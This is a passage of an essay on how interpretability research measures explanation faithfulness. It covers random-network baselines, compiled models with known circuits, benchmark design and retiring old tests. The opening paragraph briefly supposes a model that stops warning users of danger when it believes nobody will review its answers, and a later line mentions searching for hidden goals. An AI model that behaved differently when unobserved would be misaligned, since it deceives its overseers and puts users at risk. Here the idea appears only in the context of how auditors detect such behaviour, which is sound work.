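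Prediction is also the best way to deal with rare behaviour. An auditor who samples at random needs about 30,000 prompts for a good chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. If an explanation implies that a model stops warning users of danger whenever it believes nobody will review its answers, an auditor can test it with a few dozen prompts that create that belief. But this works only for mechanisms that someone has already found, and a correct prediction about one is not evidence that the model has no others.

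## How could the field keep its measures open to change?

A field can rely on a popular metric and still replace it later, as long as researchers check the metric regularly and earlier results stay useful after a switch. Interpretability researchers have tried several kinds of check, mostly on a small scale. They have done less about two habits that help keep metrics in use after they stop being useful. People who invent a method often choose the tests for it, and benchmark designers usually build benchmarks to last.

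### Justifying a metric by its use

The easiest reason to give for a metric is that earlier papers used it. Shanklin and colleagues ask for a better one. In their framework, anyone who chooses a faithfulness metric has to answer three questions:

1. Which altered inputs should we compare with the original?
2. What must the model do on those inputs for the explanation to get credit?
3. How should we combine the results into one score?

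Familiar metrics answer them differently.

| Metric | Altered inputs | What earns credit | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the selected words | A large fall in the model's score | None, as there is only one comparison |
| Insertion | Inputs with more and more of the top features restored | A high score | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | A fall close to the one the explanation predicts | Average |

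Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to notices that tell people why a bank refused them credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, had proposed a way to choose the reasons. Their procedure starts from the profile of an approved applicant and changes one factor at a time, such as credit history, to match the refused applicant's. It records how much each change raises the predicted risk. The order of the changes can affect these amounts, so the procedure averages them over every possible order. The notice then lists the factors with the largest averages.

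The main reason for a refusal depends on which approved profile the applicant is compared with. In an invented example, each missed payment adds 0.5 to the risk score, and each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.05. The refused applicant has missed two payments and uses 60 per cent of her credit. If she is compared with someone who barely qualified, with no missed payments and 50 per cent in use, her missed payments add 1.0 and her credit use adds 0.5. If she is compared with a very strong applicant who uses 10 per cent, her credit use adds 2.5 and becomes the main reason.

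Shanklin and colleagues prefer to compare a rejected applicant with one who barely qualified, because the notice should explain why the application failed rather than why it wasn't excellent. One example in the official guidance makes a similar comparison. The bank's researchers allowed for comparison with a barely qualified applicant, but illustrated their procedure with a much stronger one.

The setting gives less guidance about factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.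 If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open, and they leave the second and third questions about the bank's procedure to later work.

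This remedy makes researchers less likely to choose a measure by convention, because they can't answer any of the three questions by citing its popularity. It requires thought more than computing time, but it makes scores harder to compare, since a credit notice and a search for bugs may need different metrics. Credit law helped settle one of the choices here, but a researcher looking for hidden goals in a model has no such guidance.

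### Testing against random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 false findings.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal activity that correlated with whether each sentence was positive. They found some, and a probe could also partly predict the sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests is enough to remove weak correlations like these. The harder cases are findings well above chance but no stronger than those the same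 method produces on a random network.

Their basic remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomized copies of the network. If k of B copies do at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If a probe is 78 per cent accurate on a trained model and none of 20 random copies reaches that figure, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three copies reach it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the finding is no longer convincing. Researchers can also randomize one part of the network, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version. Each control rules out a different mistake.

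These checks take little compute. Several need at most one run of the model, and none requires retraining an existing model. They also make a high score on an established metric less rewarding, because it has to beat the score the same procedure gets from a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to heatmaps in 2018. Méloux and colleagues regard the circuit tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing example of what they recommend.

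But two incompatible explanations can both pass, for instance when either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer and each explanation names a different one. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem. They propose treating an explanation as a small model that answers questions about the large one, and scoring it by its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

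D measures how far apart the two answers are. Circuit faithfulness is a special case in which the questions are about what happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Asking more kinds of question can help distinguish between the rival explanations. In the example, ablating only the first head leaves the answer unchanged, which refutes the claim that the model needs that head. When the evidence can't distinguish between the explanations, the researcher should report all of them.

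Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, were statistical remedies invented one case at a time. This is their answer to researchers who may say that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### Models with known mechanisms

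A random network should contain no relevant mechanism. At the other extreme, researchers can build a network whose mechanism they know completely. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

With thousands of compiled models, a researcher can score an automatic method against known answers. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read a compiled model's weights and write out the original program. It reproduced just over 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, but more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the originals. So about four programs in ten matched the original's behaviour but not its text, a difference that a test of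 behaviour alone could not have detected.

Compiled models look very unlike trained ones, though. Most of their weights are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made 86 more realistic models with known circuits. For most of them, the process was:

1. Compile a program with Tracr, so that the job of each component is known.
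2. Assign each of those components to one in a new network, which also has spare components.
3. Run both networks on one input, but replace a component's signal with its signal from another input. Train the new network to respond as the compiled one does.
4. Replace the signals of the spare components too, and penalize the new network if its output changes.

An earlier version of this training left out the last step, so spare components could perform part of the task and make the answer key wrong. Each of the main models took about one to eight hours to train on a single GPU.

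The benchmark helped settle whether ACDC outperforms a rival search method. Conmy and colleagues had not been able to separate the two clearly, but ACDC did better on 16 of the new models, with a p-value of about 0.0004. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether their models were realistic. Ablating the parts ACDC rejected had effects on their models that were closer to those on ordinarily trained networks than to those on compiled ones.

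Researchers can use planted mechanisms to test metrics as well as methods, as Chanin did in his audit of the SAE benchmarks. The main drawback is that models with planted mechanisms are less realistic. Nobody is likely to compile a full language model, and each InterpBench model does only one task, so it has too few features to be a good test of SAEs. A metric that fails on these models has a serious problem, but one that passes may still fail on a model with thousands of overlapping abilities.

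### More metrics, new tasks and hidden tests

Reporting several metrics makes it easier to drop one of them later. Averaging ranks across those metrics is less safe, because adding weaker methods to the comparison can change which method wins. Suppose method A ranks first on two metrics and second on a third, while method B does the reverse. A wins with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If methods C and D are then added, and both rank below A and B on the first two metrics but between them on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B wins.

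| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. This reversal is a reason to publish the separate columns alongside the average ranks that Klein and colleagues recommended.

Researchers also need to check metrics against each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two old ideas from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks, that tests of the same ability should rank models similarly and that tests of different abilities should not. The same check would suit faithfulness metrics. Two metrics that both test whether the selected words are *enough* should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of whether the words are *necessary*. If they don't, differences in what the metrics claim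 to measure can't fully explain their disagreement, and some of it is probably error.

Adding new tasks weakens the advantage of a familiar one, which is why MIB includes them. But someone has to write the prompts, and researchers may skip the new tasks, as most teams did in the 2025 competition. Hidden test sets such as MIB's make it harder to tune a method to particular examples, but an organization has to run them.

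A more ambitious idea is to renew the test constantly by adding examples that the current best models get wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that progress under such schemes can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Replacing a test occasionally, for a stated reason, may therefore be better than changing it all the time.

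### Who chooses the test

LRP and RISE each won on metrics introduced by the method's own inventors. This can happen without any cheating, because people who think hard about one kind of explanation will naturally design tests for it. Researchers also have an incentive to favor tests their methods do well on. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which researchers have to justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a benchmark.

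The obvious remedy is for the inventors to hand over their code and let someone else choose the models, data and metrics. Competitions already work roughly like this, and so did the large comparison by Klein and colleagues, who took their metrics from existing software libraries. Another option is preregistration, in which researchers publish their study plan before seeing the results. Psychologists adopted it after many of their findings turned out to be false positives.

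Outsiders might also choose the wrong test, such as checking whether the selected words were necessary when the inventors claim only that they were enough. It would be sensible for the inventors to state the claim, using the three questions from Shanklin and colleagues, and for outsiders to choose how to test it. Papers would then take longer to produce and contain fewer tables of favourable results. If the same outsiders tested everything, they could also become the kind of central agency that Brigham feared would stop the SAT from developing.

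### What a benchmark can support

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied why benchmarks helped machine learning so much even though they broke the rules of statistics. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but thinks they can be fixed.

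The main positive finding in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. Researchers made ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that was as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main image classifiers of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the classifiers ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. So a benchmark can be good evidence that one model is better than another, even if the accuracy figure means little on other datasets.

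Hardt thinks this stability is weaker for today's language models. They train on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen more material relevant to a test than another. He suggests training every model on the same test-relevant material before comparing them. When a benchmark combines many tasks, the more varied they are, the more the overall ranking depends on irrelevant changes, such as which weak models are included. Language models also can't easily replace human judges. When the models under test are at least as good as the model judging them, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

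The case for ImageNet may not extend to interpretability, because the ImageNet studies changed the images but kept the same measure, accuracy. In interpretability, people disagree about which measure to use, and rankings can change with the measure or even from one image to the next. Researchers could fairly easily find out, one measure at a time, whether averages over many images produce stable rankings.

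Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates two uses of a benchmark. A developer can use a score as a compass, to see whether a change is an improvement, and a wrong reading usually wastes only the developer's time. A regulator needs a certificate that the system is good enough, and a mistake can hurt people who had no say in the test. A faithfulness score might be adequate for choosing between two circuit-finding methods but useless for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

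### Foundations first or useful tasks first?

Researchers disagree about what to fix first. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, they reported that 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. Although 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, only 11 per cent included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

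They conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding on goals and tests. They want researchers to define their goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal. Researchers should also name a real use for the explanation and evaluate it in that use. They would keep automatic metrics, but only after researchers have shown that better scores go with better decisions by the people who use the explanations.

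Google DeepMind's interpretability team would start with useful tasks. Deep learning offers some support for this approach, since its methods worked long before anyone had a good theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, its increasingly accurate predictions, and that explainability has no equivalent. This is a strong objection to inventing more methods without a good test, but a weaker one to DeepMind's plan, which uses tasks to measure progress. But Méloux and colleagues warn that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no random baseline.

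In his retrospective, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Suraj Srinivas, who co-wrote the foundations paper, hopes for something like ImageNet, a well-defined challenge on which progress would mean progress in understanding models. A shared challenge would make weak methods easier to spot. It could also produce the kind of lock-in that interpretability has mostly avoided, especially if the field agreed on the challenge before knowing which definition of faithfulness suits which use.

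The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The foundations paper does not ask anyone to stop developing methods, accepts that research can start from an application, and exempts work on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. It is probably best to first define one claim for one use, then test it on a real task with proper controls, and revise the definition if the test goes badly. A definition for the whole field can wait until several narrower ones have worked.

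### Replacing a test without losing the record

Changing a metric makes new results hard to compare with old ones. If a circuit method scored 0.80 on last year's test and a new one scores 0.85 on this year's, nobody can tell whether the new method is better or the test is easier. A field that changes its tests too often can't show that it is making progress, and researchers can report results on whichever version suits them.

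The SAT's makers dealt with this by equating, which required each new version to resemble the old ones. Interpretability has an easier option. The students of 1941 could not come back and take a new SAT, but researchers can rerun an old method on a new test if they still have its code, the model and the data. They could therefore replace a test in stages:

1. Publish the new test and a date for retiring the old one, perhaps two years later.
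2. During the overlap, run the same group of established methods on both tests, along with a random baseline.
3. Compare the two rankings, and publish the scores side by side.
4. On the retirement date, stop using the old test to rank new methods, but keep it available so that anyone can check an earlier result.

The table shows invented scores for an old test and two possible replacements. The last row shows how well each replacement's ranking of the four real methods agrees with the old test's, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse.

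| Method | Old test | Replacement X | Replacement Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Random baseline | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation with the old test | | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Replacement X is harder but gives a similar order, so the old rankings remain a rough guide. Similarly, Koyejo reports that when researchers made new test images for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models hardly changed. Replacement Y evidently measures something else. Including the random baseline would raise its correlation with the old test from −0.8 to 0.1, but only because both tests rank random explanations last. Y may well be the better test, but researchers should not convert old scores into new ones, and the earlier results apply only to what the old test measured.

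The overlap can also reveal differences in procedure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its rankings with those of HELM, an established collection of model evaluations, on the benchmarks they shared. The rank correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM had shown the models examples of the answer format. The comparison covered only three models, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that changing the set-up can change how models rank on the same questions.

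Running two tests roughly doubles the computing time for a while, which matters little for circuit scores but much more for tests like ROAR. A fixed date could also retire a test that still works. But waiting until everyone agrees that a test is obsolete is risky too, as the history of the SAT's scale shows.

IOI on GPT-2 Small would be a good first benchmark to phase out, since the better methods have almost no room left to improve on it. The organizers of a future competition could report IOI scores for two more years while basing the overall ranking on MIB's newer tasks. They would probably have to lend computing time to smaller teams.
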